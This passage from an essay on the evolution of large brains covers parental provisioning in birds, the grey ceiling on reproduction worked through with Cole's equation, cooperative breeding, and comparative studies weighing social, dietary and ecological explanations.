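These problems get worse as the adult brain gets larger. A young animal that had to support itself would run short of energy for most of its development, unless it grew so slowly that it would probably die before it could breed. Parents can solve the problem by supplying the energy themselves. Van Schaik and colleagues use the term "parental provisioning" for all the energy that parents put into their young, including egg yolk, milk, food, carrying and warmth.

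Growth patterns fit this account. While parents provide the energy, the brain nearly doubles in weight when the body does. After the parents stop, the brain grows by only about 15 percent when the body doubles in mammals and in birds that feed their young in the nest, because their brains are nearly complete by then. In birds that don't feed their young after hatching, and in cold-blooded animals, the increase is about 40 percent, because more of the brain remains to be built when the young start feeding themselves. But the growth curves would look the same if parents stopped feeding their young because the brain was finished.

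### The study of 1,176 birds

Birds make a good test because species raise their young in different ways. Altricial chicks, such as those of finches and robins, hatch helpless and depend on their parents for food. Precocial chicks, such as those of chickens and ducks, soon walk and feed themselves, so nearly all the energy they get from their parents comes from the egg. In a study that van Schaik and colleagues discuss, Michael Griesser and colleagues compared 1,176 bird species. They recorded each species' relative brain size, egg and clutch size, how long parents fed their young, and many ecological and social traits, including diet, climate, migration, pair bonds and group size.

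Altricial species had larger brains for their size than precocial ones, and among altricial species those that fed their young longer had larger brains. Species that laid fewer and relatively larger eggs also had larger brains. Once the analysis included provisioning, the social traits no longer predicted brain size, and only a few ecological traits did, mainly migration and feeding in trees. In *New bird brain study shows evolving a big brain depends on having*, an article for The Conversation, members of the team wrote that cognitive and social factors are no longer the leading ones.

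The results can be read more cautiously. Provisioning alone explained 50 percent of the variation in relative brain size, ecological and social traits alone explained 38 percent, and both together explained 57 percent. Ecological and social traits therefore add only 7 percentage points to what provisioning explains. But if the two sets of traits had explained entirely separate parts of the variation, together they would have explained 88 percent, so about 31 points could be due to either.

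Van Schaik and colleagues suggest two reasons for the overlap. Provisioning and social or ecological success may depend on the same abilities, and provisioning may appear more important in the analysis because it is easier to measure. Researchers can record the number of days parents feed a chick far more precisely than the mental demands of living in a flock. Alternatively, the usual social and ecological traits may never have mattered much, and may appear in so many studies because the data are available.

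Provisioning may also be one way intelligence increases fitness. Cleverer parents might find more food and lose fewer nests to predators, and therefore be able to feed their chicks for longer. An analysis that holds feeding time constant would then exclude this benefit and underestimate how useful intelligence is.

In a separate study of 1,886 bird species, *Sociality, ecology and developmental constraints predict variation in brain size across birds*, Hardie and Cooney (2022) also found a strong effect of whether chicks hatch helpless, but the way a species finds its food remained a strong predictor of brain size. Provisioning seems well established as one important influence on bird brains, but whether the effect of ecology nearly disappears may depend on which traits researchers include and how they measure them.

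### Warm and cold bodies

The average bird or mammal has a brain about ten times as large as that of a cold-blooded vertebrate of the same body size. Song and colleagues looked for the cause in data on newborn size for 2,580 vertebrate species and body temperature for 1,059. They used newborn size as a measure of how much parents invest in each offspring before it hatches or is born. In the cold-blooded groups they tested, newborn size and adult brain size were unrelated among species that abandon their eggs. The two were related in several groups that guard their eggs, carry them or nourish the embryos. Nearly half the shark and ray species in the sample nourish their embryos beyond the yolk, and although most sharks and rays are cold-blooded, their relative brain sizes are similar to those of precocial birds.

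Temperature matters because the brain takes a larger share of an animal's energy when the animal is cold. Cooling greatly reduces the energy the body as a whole uses, but only slightly reduces the energy the brain uses. Song and colleagues also found that parental investment and temperature reinforce each other. With both measured in units of the typical spread among species, the effect of newborn size on brain size was 0.23 at average body temperature, about 0.34 one unit warmer, and about 0.12 one unit colder. This could explain why coelacanths and hagfishes, which have remarkably large young but live in cold water, still have small brains.

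The temperature data are rough despite the large sample. For fishes, Song and colleagues had to use water temperature in place of body temperature, although some sharks are up to 20 °C warmer than the sea around them. Within classes, warmer species had significantly larger brains only among mammals, birds, and sharks and their relatives. The comparison between warm-blooded and cold-blooded animals also rests on very few separate origins of warm blood, because birds and mammals each inherited it from their own early ancestors, along with many other traits that might affect the brain.

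### Which came first

Szymon Drobniak, a co-author of the bird study, told Science in Poland (*Parental involvement affects brain size in birds*) that bird brains began to change only after parental care had changed. If so, brains grew after a lineage became better able to supply the energy they needed, as the payoff explanation predicts. The family tree of birds gives this sequence some support. The oldest lineages are mostly precocial and have small brains, and the best-known groups with large brains, including parrots, crows and owls, belong to a branch in which extensive feeding of the young became the norm about 65 million years ago.

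The correlations can't establish that order. Longer feeding and larger brains would go together if longer feeding allowed larger brains to evolve, but also if larger brains came first and parents then needed longer to raise young that had more to learn. A third factor, such as safe nesting places, could have encouraged both. Griesser and colleagues tried to separate such possibilities with path analysis, in which researchers draw several diagrams of what causes what and check how well each fits the data. They can compare only the diagrams they think to draw, and some diagrams with opposite arrows fit equally well. Van Schaik and colleagues expect feedback, in which better-fed young grow into cleverer parents who can feed their own young better still, and they point out that most standard methods assume that causation runs in only one direction.

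The large number of species doesn't solve this problem, because switches from precocial to altricial young were rare, and hundreds of related species may have inherited both their large brains and their way of raising chicks from the same ancestor. The statistical models allow for shared ancestry, but there are still few switches to analyze.

Parental feeding also can't be the whole explanation, because many birds that feed their young have brains of unexceptional size. Most small songbirds bring food to helpless chicks, yet relative to body size, their brains are only somewhat larger than those of precocial birds and much smaller than a crow's or a parrot's. Parental feeding had already solved the bootstrapping problem for these birds, at least for a brain of moderate size. A larger brain may have brought them too little benefit, or the changes needed to build it may never have arisen, and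 we can't determine which from measurements of energy use.

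## Slow reproduction and the grey ceiling

Isler and van Schaik's explanation of why intelligent mammals are rare depends on their finding that a longer life does not make up for the slow breeding that comes with a large brain. How serious this is for a species depends on its death rate and on how much help mothers get with their young.

### How a large brain slows breeding

A mother can pass only a limited amount of energy to her young each day, so she has to supply a larger brain for longer, first through the placenta and then through milk. Consistent with this, Barton and Capellini (2011) found in *Maternal investment, life histories and the costs of brain growth in mammals* that brain growth before birth correlates with the length of pregnancy, and brain growth after birth with the length of nursing. Nursing also tends to delay the next pregnancy, so late weaning means a longer gap between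 births. Because of the bootstrapping problem, a weaned animal with a large brain needs years before it can feed itself well, let alone feed young.

Burkart, Cerrito and colleagues (2025) write in *Cooperative Breeding as a Likely Early Catalyst of Human Evolution* that primate species with larger brains have longer pregnancies, nurse for longer, wait longer between births and first give birth at a later age. Despite living longer, these species have fewer offspring in total.

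In other mammals, too, females of larger-brained species produce fewer offspring a year. According to *The Expensive Brain* (2009), larger-brained mammals of all kinds have larger newborns. Among species that bear one well-developed infant at a time, as most monkeys do, those with larger brains also take longer to grow up, while larger-brained species that bear litters of helpless young have smaller litters instead. Isler and van Schaik explain that most species with litters are short of energy for the young rather than time to raise them, so they have fewer young at once without growing up more slowly.

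*Large-brained mammals live longer* (2010) found that, across 493 species, mammals with larger brains for their body size live and breed for longer. Minias and Podlaszczuk (2017), in *Longevity is associated with relative brain size in birds*, found the same in 384 bird species, although the correlation was fairly weak. In birds, the main differences in brain size evolved before the main differences in lifespan, which suggests that larger brains led to longer lives. This might be because more flexible animals are better at finding food in bad years or avoiding predators.

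A long life may also just come with slow growth. Isler and van Schaik consider it rather futile to look for a single trait that links brain size to the pace of life, because lifespan, age at maturity and birth rate all change together. Whichever of these researchers have measured most accurately will tend to show the strongest link in a statistical analysis.

### Why a longer life is not enough

To find out how much the extra years help, Isler and Van Schaik estimated the maximum rate of population increase, or r_max, for 536 species of mammals and 399 species of birds. This is the fastest rate at which a population could grow in ideal conditions. They used an equation that the ecologist LaMont Cole published in 1954:

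1 = e^(−r) + b e^(−rα) − b e^(−r(ω+1))

Here α is a female's age at her first birth, ω is her age at her last, and b is the number of daughters she has per year. The equation assumes that no female dies before her last birth.

The equation discounts daughters born later. In a population that grows at rate r, a daughter born x years from now joins a larger population and makes up a smaller share of it, so she counts for only e^(−rx) as much as a daughter born today. The solution is the value of r at which all the daughters a newborn female will have, discounted in this way, add up to one. r can't be isolated with ordinary algebra, so a computer has to find it by trial.

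Two hypothetical apes differ in how often they give birth, and half of each ape's babies are daughters. The first has a baby every 5.5 years, so b is 0.5/5.5, or about 0.091. The second has one every eight years, so b is 0.5/8, or 0.0625. The third row of the table favours the slower ape by assuming, impossibly, that it lives and breeds for ever.

| Age at first birth | Years between births | Age at last birth | r_max | Years for the population to double | Yearly change if 3 percent die each year |
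|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 5.5 | 45 | 0.038 | 18 | +0.8 percent |
| 20 | 8 | 50 | 0.019 | 36 | −1.1 percent |
| 20 | 8 | none | 0.033 | 21 | +0.2 percent |

The slower ape breeds until 50 instead of 45, but its population grows only half as fast. Even if it never stopped breeding, its population would still grow more slowly. Daughters born late in life add little to growth, because by then the faster ape's early daughters already have daughters.

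The last column assumes that 3 percent of the animals of every age die each year, which multiplies the yearly growth factor by 0.97. The faster ape's population still grows, while the slower ape's halves about every 60 years. The faster ape can withstand a death rate of up to about 3.8 percent a year, and the slower one only about 1.9 percent. If larger brains keep slowing reproduction, the death rate that a species can withstand keeps falling until it reaches the actual death rate.

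Isler and van Schaik call the brain size at which this happens the grey ceiling. A species is at risk some way below that size because, as they point out, a population that breeds very slowly can't recover quickly from a crash or evolve quickly when its surroundings change. They give the orangutan as an example of a species at risk because it can't evolve quickly, even though few adult orangutans die from outside causes.

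Isler and Van Schaik found that r_max fell as brain mass rose in their sample of mammals and birds, and that it was more closely linked to brain mass than to body mass. Biologists had long known that large animals breed slowly, and this finding suggested that much of the effect they had attributed to body size was due to the brain. However, Gonzalez Voyer (2016) notes that the statistical models included brain size and body size at the same time. The two are so closely correlated that such models have trouble separating their effects. It is well established that large-brained species breed slowly, but it is less certain how much of the delay is due to the brain itself.

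Cole's equation also ignores the possibility that a cleverer animal may be less likely to die in any given year. It counts only the benefit of breeding to a later age. If a better brain cut the slower-breeding ape's death rate in the example from 3 percent to 1 percent a year, its population would grow by 0.9 percent a year, slightly faster than the other ape's. So the study gives good evidence that a longer breeding life doesn't make up for slow breeding, but it doesn't rule out that a lower death rate could.

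Whether a brain can prevent that many deaths depends on what kills the animal. Isler and van Schaik describe a "life-history filter" that keeps large brains from evolving where predators kill many animals, however clever the animals are. This may be why relatively large brains are most common in the larger-bodied groups of mammals, which have fewer predators. It may also explain why tree squirrels and ground squirrels differ in relative brain size, since otherwise they differ mainly in how often predators catch them.

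### Where the ceiling lies for apes

Burkart and colleagues estimate that the ceiling on brain size is about 665 cubic centimetres for primates that raise their young without help. The average female brain is 326 cubic centimetres in bonobos, 434 in gorillas and 1,213 in humans. By this estimate, a great ape with a brain the size of ours could not persist if mothers raised their young alone. Isler and van Schaik had earlier put the ceiling at 600 to 700 cubic centimetres, a range they called tentative and conservative.

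The estimate of the ceiling is somewhat uncertain because researchers extrapolate it from smaller-brained species. The ceiling is about one and a half times the size of a gorilla's brain, and no living primate that breeds without help comes near it, so they have nothing to check the estimate against. It also depends on death rates, and a population with fewer deaths would have a higher ceiling. Richerson and Boyd (2020), in *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages*, report that adult death rates are lower among human hunter-gatherers than among chimpanzees, so longer survival may partly explain how humans exceeded the ceiling.

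The figure also does not apply outside the primates, since a sperm whale's brain is more than ten times that size. Isler and van Schaik hold that every lineage has its own ceiling, which depends on how its members live and raise their young.

If the estimate is right, the ceiling explains why no unaided ape has a human-sized brain, but not why the brains of living apes stopped growing where they did. Gorilla brains are about two thirds of the ceiling size and bonobo brains half, so something else must have kept them from growing further, unless the danger of extinction is already serious at those sizes.

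### How help raises the ceiling

Allomaternal care is help in raising young from anyone other than the mother, including the father. A mother whose young get food from others can wean them sooner, and once she stops nursing she can conceive again. Burkart and colleagues note that human mothers, unlike other great apes, have their next child before the last one is independent. Among nomadic foragers without contraception, births are about 3.3 years apart. Richerson and Boyd put the shortest human birth interval at nearly half that of other apes.

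If the slower ape in the example still has its first baby at 20 and its last at 50, but has one every 3.3 years instead of every eight, its r_max rises from 0.019 to 0.047. If 3 percent died each year, its population would grow by 1.6 percent a year, twice the growth rate of the ape that starts at 14. Help that shortens the interval therefore raises population growth far more than breeding without an age limit would, and the young can still take 20 years to grow up.

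This is also why, according to Isler and Van Schaik, r_max does not fall steeply with brain size in most altricial birds. It does not fall steeply in cooperatively breeding mammals either, in which several group members help raise the young, but it does in precocial birds. This pattern is expected if large brains reduce breeding mainly by overloading mothers.

Across placental mammals, species with more allomaternal care have larger brains. Isler and van Schaik report that the link holds separately within land-living carnivores and within rodents, after allowing for diet and whether the animals are active at night. But they count care by fathers as well as by wider groups of helpers, so fathers may account for part of the link.

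Researchers disagree about who the main human helpers were. Kristen Hawkes and her colleagues proposed grandmothers, after observing that older women among the Hadza of Tanzania dig up plenty of starchy tubers. Richerson and Boyd answer that in two South American foraging peoples, the Ache and the Hiwi, grandmothers produce little surplus food compared with men. They accept that grandmothers may have mattered more when brains were smaller and children needed less. They also argue that helpers of either sex can feed other people's children only because they have tools and techniques learned from earlier generations, so without culture the grey ceiling would apply to humans too.

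### Did shared care come before large brains?

Helpless infants, large brains, rich food and shared care all support one another in living humans, so it is hard to tell which came first. In *How Our Ancestors Broke through the Gray Ceiling*, Isler and van Schaik (2012) used comparisons between species to argue that early members of our genus already bred cooperatively. Burkart and colleagues consider four changes as possible starting points for the process and reject three.

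One candidate is walking upright, which narrowed the birth canal and so might have forced mothers to give birth early to infants who needed more care. Burkart and colleagues reply that our ancestors walked upright for millions of years before their brains kept growing rapidly after birth, as modern human brains do.

Another explanation is that selection directly favoured early birth because the brain has more to learn from outside the womb. Burkart and colleagues argue against this by citing evidence that babies born prematurely do worse. Husby and colleagues followed 1.2 million Danish children and found that those born prematurely had lower school grades at 15 or 16, even after allowing for illness and family background. Among 227,403 young men, IQ at 18 was lower the more premature the birth. This is good evidence that birth at 28 weeks does harm, but it doesn't rule out that birth at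 40 weeks could have had advantages over birth at the 11 months that one model predicts for an ape with our brain.

The third candidate is a richer diet. Burkart and colleagues accept that our ancestors needed one, but doubt that a mother with a helpless infant could have hunted or gathered enough of it alone. They also argue that better food would have met the energy needs of a larger brain but would not have sped up the slow birth rate. This second argument seems too strong, since a better-fed mother may well wean earlier and conceive again sooner. Diet could therefore have raised the ceiling somewhat without any helpers.

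That leaves shared care, which Burkart and colleagues conclude must have been extensive before large brains evolved. They also cite evidence from fossil teeth that early weaning preceded large brains. But if an unaided ape can persist with a brain of up to 665 cubic centimetres, the ceiling implies only that shared care had to be in place by the time our ancestors' brains approached that size. Their brains could have grown by half from the size of a gorilla's before they needed it, so care may have developed along with the brain instead of ahead of it. Richerson and Boyd consider it possible that growing brains drove the evolution of shared care, and think the fossil record is too poor to settle the exact order.

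### The marmoset problem

The evidence hardest to reconcile with this account comes from primates. Marmosets and tamarins, small monkeys of Central and South America, are the only primates besides humans that fully qualify as cooperative breeders. In *Fundamental problems with the cooperative breeding hypothesis*, Thornton, McAuliffe and colleagues (2016) point out that these monkeys have the highest reproductive output of any primates but relatively small brains. Non-human primate species that provide more care for their young do not tend to have larger brains. An earlier comparison of crows and their relatives, some of which also breed cooperatively, found no link either.

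Lack of time is an unlikely explanation. Marmosets and tamarins split about 20 to 22 million years ago from their closest relatives that breed without helpers, while the human and chimpanzee lineages split only about six million years ago. Cooperative breeding in the crow group goes back some 30 million years.

Thornton and colleagues also object to the hypothesis's logic. Burkart and van Schaik had agreed earlier in the dispute that there was little evidence that raising young together poses special mental challenges, and said that such care promotes larger brains only by removing limits. But a mother who saves energy because others help her could use it to have more or larger young, or to live longer herself. The hypothesis doesn't explain why she should put it into her offspring's brains instead, so Thornton and colleagues ask what made larger brains useful to our ancestors in particular.

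Isler and van Schaik had already offered an answer to the marmoset problem in their 2014 review. Helpers in other primates mostly carry infants, and much of a monkey's brain growth takes place in the womb, where helpers can do little. Figures in Burkart and colleagues give this some support. Newborn humans have about 30 percent of their adult brain mass, chimpanzees about 40 percent, and most other primates between 40 and 70 percent. Human helpers can therefore feed a child during most of its brain growth. However, Thornton and colleagues mention that marmoset and tamarin adults also let begging young take food from them, so at least some of their help comes while the brain is still growing.

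In their 2025 paper, Burkart and colleagues explain the difference by what each lineage started with. Our ancestors inherited large, slowly developing brains from earlier apes and then evolved shared care, as marmosets did separately. The explanation is reasonable, but no other living primate has this combination, so comparisons between living primates can't test it. Thornton and colleagues asked for a mathematical model that would derive definite predictions from the hypothesis, and the argument by elimination does not provide one.

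Marmosets confirm part of the account by showing that help can greatly increase a primate's fertility. They breed too fast for a grey ceiling to be holding them back, yet their brains stayed small. Anyone who thinks a larger brain would benefit almost any animal that could support it has to explain why marmosets, which had helpers, had more babies instead. The simplest explanation within the payoff view is that more babies benefited a small monkey with many predators more than a better brain would have. If so, shared care allowed human brains to grow, but something else must explain why they did.

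### A limit on evolving or on lasting?

Natural selection can favour a trait that helps individuals leave more descendants than others in their population, even if it makes the population more likely to go extinct. Suppose a forest holds as many apes as it can feed, so the average female leaves one daughter who survives to breed. A female with a slightly larger brain gives birth less often but loses fewer of her young, so she leaves 1.05 on average. As her descendants spread, the population's r_max may fall. The lower r_max does no harm until an epidemic kills most of the apes and the survivors breed too slowly to recover.

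In that case, a larger brain increases fitness up to the ceiling, and the ceiling limits only how long the species lasts. Isler and van Schaik mostly describe it as a limit on which populations are viable. Large brains would then be rare partly because the species that evolved them kept dying out. If anything, this suggests that such brains are not hard to design, because evolution would have had to produce them more often than we see them today.

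The ceiling can also prevent large brains from evolving at all. If epidemics or droughts are frequent, the population spends much of its time recovering, and during a recovery the females who breed fastest leave the most descendants. Selection then works against slow breeding well before the species is in danger, so the payoff of a large brain in individual fitness is low.

Evidence from living species is mixed on whether larger brains raise or lower the risk of extinction. Van Schaik and Song report that primates and birds with larger brains have more stable populations and are less likely to die out locally. *Social bonds in birds are associated with brain size* also links large brains in birds to resilience to population decline. But Gonzalez Voyer found that larger-brained mammals are more vulnerable to extinction today, because they have longer pregnancies, wean their young later and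 bear smaller litters.

These results can all be true, because intelligence may help a population avoid crashes by finding other food when the usual food fails, while slow breeding makes any crash more dangerous. Which effect is larger depends on the threat. Many mammals now face hunting and habitat loss, which can kill adults faster than a slow breeder can replace them, even if it copes well with drought. A large brain may therefore have been less dangerous for most of the past than present-day extinction risk suggests.

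## What larger brains are good for: comparisons of social life, ecology and diet

The marmosets suggest that even a species able to support a larger brain will evolve one only if it brings some benefit. Biologists have proposed that a larger brain helps animals manage relationships within a group, find food, cope with changing surroundings, avoid predators and learn from one another. Nearly all the evidence comes from comparing species that live in different ways.

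### How the comparisons work

To find out whether life in large groups goes with large brains, a researcher collects the average brain mass, body mass and group size of many species and fits an equation such as

log(brain mass) = a + b × log(body mass) + c × log(group size) + remainder

Here a, b and c are the constants that give the best fit, and the remainder is the part of a species' brain mass that the equation does not predict. The equation includes body mass because bigger animals have bigger brains whatever their social life. If c is clearly above zero, species in larger groups tend to have larger brains than species of the same body mass in smaller groups.

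Ordinary regression wrongly treats every species as independent evidence. Chimpanzees and bonobos both have large brains mainly because their common ancestor did, so together they count for little more than one case. Researchers correct for this with a family tree, assuming that species that separated recently will deviate from the regression's predictions in similar ways. A number called λ (lambda) sets the strength of the correction. A value of zero treats species as independent, and a value of one assumes that relatives resemble each other as much as they would if brain size had drifted at random along the branches of the tree.

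Even after this correction, c would be positive whether large groups favoured larger brains or larger brains allowed larger groups. Dunbar and Shultz, who have published many of these comparisons, acknowledge in *Why are there so many explanations for primate brain evolution?* that nearly all studies of the subject rely on correlations.

### Managing relationships

The best-known proposal is Robin Dunbar's social brain hypothesis. Members of a stable group compete for food and mates but also protect one another, so an animal does better if it can remember who supports whom and anticipate what others will do. This gets harder quickly as groups grow, because the number of pairs of animals rises from 45 in a group of 10 to 1,225 in a group of 50.

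Dunbar tested the idea in 1992 on 38 genera of primates. He divided the size of the neocortex, a region involved in memory and learning, by the size of the rest of the brain. This neocortex ratio was higher in genera that live in larger groups, but it had no relation to the share of fruit in the diet. Heldstab and colleagues cite later studies that linked brain size to group size in whales and dolphins, and to pair bonds in bats, hoofed mammals, carnivores and birds.

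The links with pair bonds suggest that the closeness of relationships may matter as much as their number, but they also make the social brain hypothesis harder to test. In Springer Nature Communities' *Investigating the evolutionary drivers of primate brain size*, DeCasien describes two studies with conflicting findings on which primates have the largest brains. One found the largest brains in monogamous species, and the other in species where several males and several females live and mate together. Both results were presented as support for the hypothesis, but neither is strong evidence for it if either can count in its favour.

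The hypothesis also has many exceptions. According to Heldstab and colleagues, it does not hold among the great apes, the primates with the largest brains. They also cite a study that found no link between brain size and male coalitions in primates, although forming coalitions should require social intelligence. They think the results are mixed because social skill seldom improves an animal's energy balance, and they expect it to favour larger brains more often where rank determines how much an animal gets to eat.

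### Finding food

Leaves are easy to find, while ripe fruit is scattered and available only for a short time, so an animal that remembers where and when trees bear fruit can avoid much searching. Other rich foods, such as nuts and hidden insects, take skill to extract. Tim Clutton-Brock and Paul Harvey reported in 1980 that brain size in primates was related to diet and to the size of a species' home range, the area in which an animal normally lives. Their sample had at most 30 species.

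DeCasien, Williams and Higham (2017) revived this view in *Primate brain size is predicted by diet but not sociality*, which compared 144 primate species. After allowing for body size and ancestry, they found that fruit-eaters had larger brains than leaf-eaters. Group size and mating system did not explain differences in brain size.

DeCasien offers two explanations for the effect of fruit. Finding and opening it may take more intelligence, or it may supply more energy for the brain. A benefit of intelligence would explain the pattern only in the first case. Grabowski, Kopperud and colleagues (2022) raise a third possibility in *Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution*. They reconstructed how diets had changed along the primate family tree and found that the pattern fitted a decrease in the brain size of leaf-eaters better than an increase in that of fruit-eaters. Leaf-eaters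 may have needed the energy for a larger digestive system, although Navarrete and colleagues found no such trade-off in their comparison of 100 mammal species. Leaf-eaters may also have stopped needing abilities that their fruit-eating ancestors had used.

Outside the primates, the evidence is mixed. Heldstab and colleagues report that rodents, frogs and birds in more complex habitats have larger brains, but that lizards and snakes do not. Across carnivores, brain size does not correlate with how demanding a species' foraging is. Demanding foraging may also enlarge the brain without raising general intelligence. The aye-aye, a lemur that taps on wood to locate the insects inside, has a greatly enlarged auditory cortex, which processes sound, and cerebellum, which helps control movement.

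### Diet or social life?

Powell, Isler and Barton (2017), in *Re-evaluating the link between brain size and behavioural ecology in primates*, tested how much that link depends on the data used. They ran the same analysis on two collections of field data, with the same brain size measurements. The analysis covered five traits: home range, group size, whether a species eats mainly leaves, whether it is active by day or night, and whether it lives on the ground or in trees.

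Home range was the only trait with a clear link to brain size in both full data sets. Based on the estimated constants, a species with a home range ten times as large would have a brain about 6 percent larger in one data set and about 10 percent larger in the other. Group size had no clear effect in either. When Powell and colleagues limited both data sets to the same species, the results changed again, and the significant trait was leaf-eating in the first and home range in the second.

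Street, Navarrete and colleagues (2017) concluded in *Coevolution of cultural intelligence, extended life history, sociality, and brain size* that larger brains had evolved together with social life, longer lives and greater reliance on learning from others. Grabowski and colleagues later found that both diet and mating system had effects on brain size, but in their analysis species living in larger groups tended to have slightly smaller brains. That pattern seems to come entirely from lemurs and their close relatives.

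| Study | Primates compared | Traits linked to larger brains or neocortices |
|---|---|---|
| Dunbar (1992) | 38 genera | Larger groups |
| DeCasien and colleagues | 144 species | Eating fruit rather than leaves |
| Powell and colleagues | 99 species | Larger home range; less consistently, activity by day and not eating leaves |
| Street and colleagues | 186 species | Larger groups, more social learning, longer life |
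| Grabowski and colleagues | 128 species | More complex mating system, not eating leaves |

### Why similar data gave different answers

The choice of species explains part of the disagreement. Much of the support for the social brain hypothesis comes from a small set of primates whose brain regions Heinz Stephan and his colleagues measured by 1981. When Powell and colleagues restricted their own data to those species, the best model included group size, and adding home range no longer improved it.

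The results also depend on which traits a study includes. According to Grabowski and colleagues' list of earlier studies, Street and colleagues tested social traits and life history but not diet. Suppose that only diet affects brain size, and that fruit-eaters have larger brains and also happen to live in larger groups. An equation that includes group size but not diet will then wrongly show that group size has a positive effect.

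Dunbar and Shultz argue that social life favours larger brains, and that primates then have to eat more fruit to fuel them. If so, controlling for diet would hide part of the effect of social life on brain size. Powell and colleagues reply that diet should then be more closely related to brain size than home range is, but they found the reverse. They add that the effects of diet and home range are hard to separate, because fruit-eaters usually need larger ranges.

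Results may also differ because researchers use different measures of brain size. Shultz and Dunbar (2022), in *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates*, reviewed 44 published analyses and found that social behaviour was consistently associated with absolute brain size and with the neocortex, while diet was associated with relative brain size. This favours the social hypothesis as an account of intelligence, because absolute brain size better predicts how primates perform on tests. But absolute brain size also depends heavily on body size, so anything else that goes with a large body may appear to be linked to the brain. The choice of measure also cannot fully explain the different results, because Powell and colleagues used whole-brain size throughout and found that an effect of group size appeared when they changed only the species included.

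The behavioural data are rough. Within one population of yellow baboons, groups ranged from 8 to 44 animals. Across baboon populations, estimates of group size vary about 20-fold and those of home range about 100-fold, yet a comparison normally uses one average for each species. Body size alone accounted for 77 percent of the variation in brain size in one of Powell and colleagues' data sets and 73 percent in the other. Adding all five traits raised these figures to 80 and 75 percent. With so little variation left to explain after allowing for body size, a few inaccurate averages could determine which trait appears to matter.

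Grabowski and colleagues had another objection, which applies to most of the earlier work. The standard method assumes that a species' brain adapts to its way of life at once. A monkey whose ancestors switched to leaves a million years ago then counts the same as one whose ancestors switched 20 million years ago. They instead assumed that natural selection pulls brain size towards the value that best suits the species' way of life:

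expected change in y per unit of time = −α × (y − θ)

Here y is the logarithm of brain size adjusted for body size, θ is the best value for that way of life, and α sets how fast y approaches θ. It takes a time of ln(2)/α for y to cover half the remaining distance. With this method, diet, mating system and group size together explained about a third of the variation that body size did not, much more than in the earlier study.

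The size of each effect is less certain. For primates in which several males and females mate with each other, switching to leaves would reduce brain size by almost half over the 73 million years that the tree covers. But the standard error is 0.54, not much smaller than the estimate of 0.67. One of the largest increases followed a single change in mating system, after the ancestors of monkeys and apes had separated from those of tarsiers. Nearly all monkeys and apes are also active by day, while tarsiers are active at night. With only one such change, it is hard to tell whether social life or something else that changed around that time was responsible.

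The speed at which brain size evolves toward its optimum bears on whether payoff or difficulty limits it. The estimated time to evolve halfway to the optimum was about 190 million years for primates as a whole, or 2.6 times the age of the primate tree, but only about 1.3 million years for the monkeys of Central and South America. If the larger figure were right, most primates would have brains far from the best size for their way of life, possibly because suitable variants were lacking. However, both estimates have wide margins of error. The apparent delay may also only reflect a wrong optimum in the model, and Grabowski and colleagues suggest that it might shrink if the model included more of the influences on brain size.

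Later work has not settled whether social life, ecology or diet best explains larger brains. According to *Why big brains?*, diet appeared in all the best models for primates, but two measures of social life were also linked to brain size. In carnivores, the evidence favored ecology. The results may differ partly because a trait that matters for monkeys need not matter for cats or lemurs.

Some researchers doubt that whole-brain size can answer the question at all. Animals that are active by day tend to have larger visual regions and smaller regions for smell, and these differences partly cancel out in total brain size. *Linking the evolution of two prefrontal brain regions* argues for comparing specific regions with specific mental tasks. This is sensible in principle, but researchers have measured individual regions in fewer species. Grabowski and colleagues note that a recent study of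 33 brain regions had data from between 17 and 58 species for each, which worsens the problem of small samples.

A larger brain may also have several uses. Heldstab and colleagues report that birds and mammals that do well in one kind of mental task tend to do well in others. A brain that evolved for finding fruit could therefore also help an animal keep track of rivals. Brain size would then be linked to group size even if social life had played no part in the brain's evolution. So researchers' failure to agree on a single cause is weak evidence about whether larger brains are useful.

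### Surviving change

According to the cognitive buffer hypothesis, an intelligent animal can change its behaviour when its surroundings change, and so survive conditions that would kill a less flexible one. The most direct evidence comes from animals people have released outside their native range. Van Schaik and colleagues cite studies of mammals, birds, reptiles and amphibians in which species with larger brains were more likely to survive in the new area. Their brains evolved before they were moved, so the new surroundings cannot have caused the differences in brain size. However, people do not choose at random which animals to release, and a species that thrives near humans may have advantages other than its brain.

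The longer lives and more stable populations of larger-brained species also fit the hypothesis. Isler and Van Schaik found that large-brained birds had longer breeding lives only among species whose chicks soon feed themselves. But Minias and Podlaszczuk later found a link between brain size and lifespan however the chicks develop, after adjusting for the number of individuals recorded per species and whether the oldest lived in captivity. Van Schaik and colleagues report a similar link in frogs but not in reptiles. Stable populations are weaker evidence, because the numbers of slow breeders may vary less simply because they can't multiply quickly in good years.

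American Scientist's *Bird Brain Evolution* (2021) reports that birds on islands tend to evolve larger brains than their mainland relatives, perhaps because they can't leave when a storm destroys their food. If brains have grown repeatedly after birds settled on islands, a modest increase must be fairly easy to evolve when conditions favour it.

The same article reports that the relation between brain and body size changed in nine groups of birds within about 10 million years after the mass extinction 66 million years ago. This would fit the buffer hypothesis, since the survivors faced exceptional upheaval. In many groups, however, the relation changed because bodies shrank faster than brains, and this shrinking may have had more to do with flight or diet than with intelligence.

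The best evidence against the buffer hypothesis is that animals in some changeable environments have smaller brains. Heldstab and colleagues report this for amphibians, placental mammals and marsupials in places where food becomes very scarce for part of the year. If an animal can't find other food, a larger brain only makes it starve sooner. Dwarf hippos and cave goats may have faced this problem on their islands, while island birds with larger brains could still find something else to eat.

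### Avoiding predators

A more intelligent animal may learn sooner which places and animals are dangerous, or notice when a predator has changed its habits. Van Schaik and colleagues cite studies of mammals and birds in which species with larger brains were better at avoiding predators. But as the life-history filter implies, having few predators could also have allowed larger brains to evolve, and it is hard to separate these two explanations by comparing living species.

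In *Evolutionary lags in the primate brain size/body size relationship revisited*, Dunbar reports that increases in primate brain size went with using large groups, rather than large bodies, as the main protection against predators. He argues that predators make large groups useful, large groups require intelligence, and fruit supplies the energy for larger brains, so diet and social life are both necessary. His account fits much of the evidence, but it relies on the same kind of correlations as the earlier studies.

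Intelligence does not help against every threat. American Scientist points out that where survival depends on a quick escape, a large brain's energy use can be a disadvantage. It also gives the example of the Carolina parakeet. When a hunter shot one bird, the flock gathered around it, which let the hunter shoot the others too. These social bonds contributed to the species' extinction.

### Learning from others

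The cultural intelligence hypothesis holds that selection for learning from others also improves an animal's ability to learn alone, so species with more chances to copy skilled companions should evolve greater intelligence. Heldstab and colleagues add that copying helps the young acquire difficult foraging skills sooner. Copying is one social ability that can directly increase an animal's energy supply.

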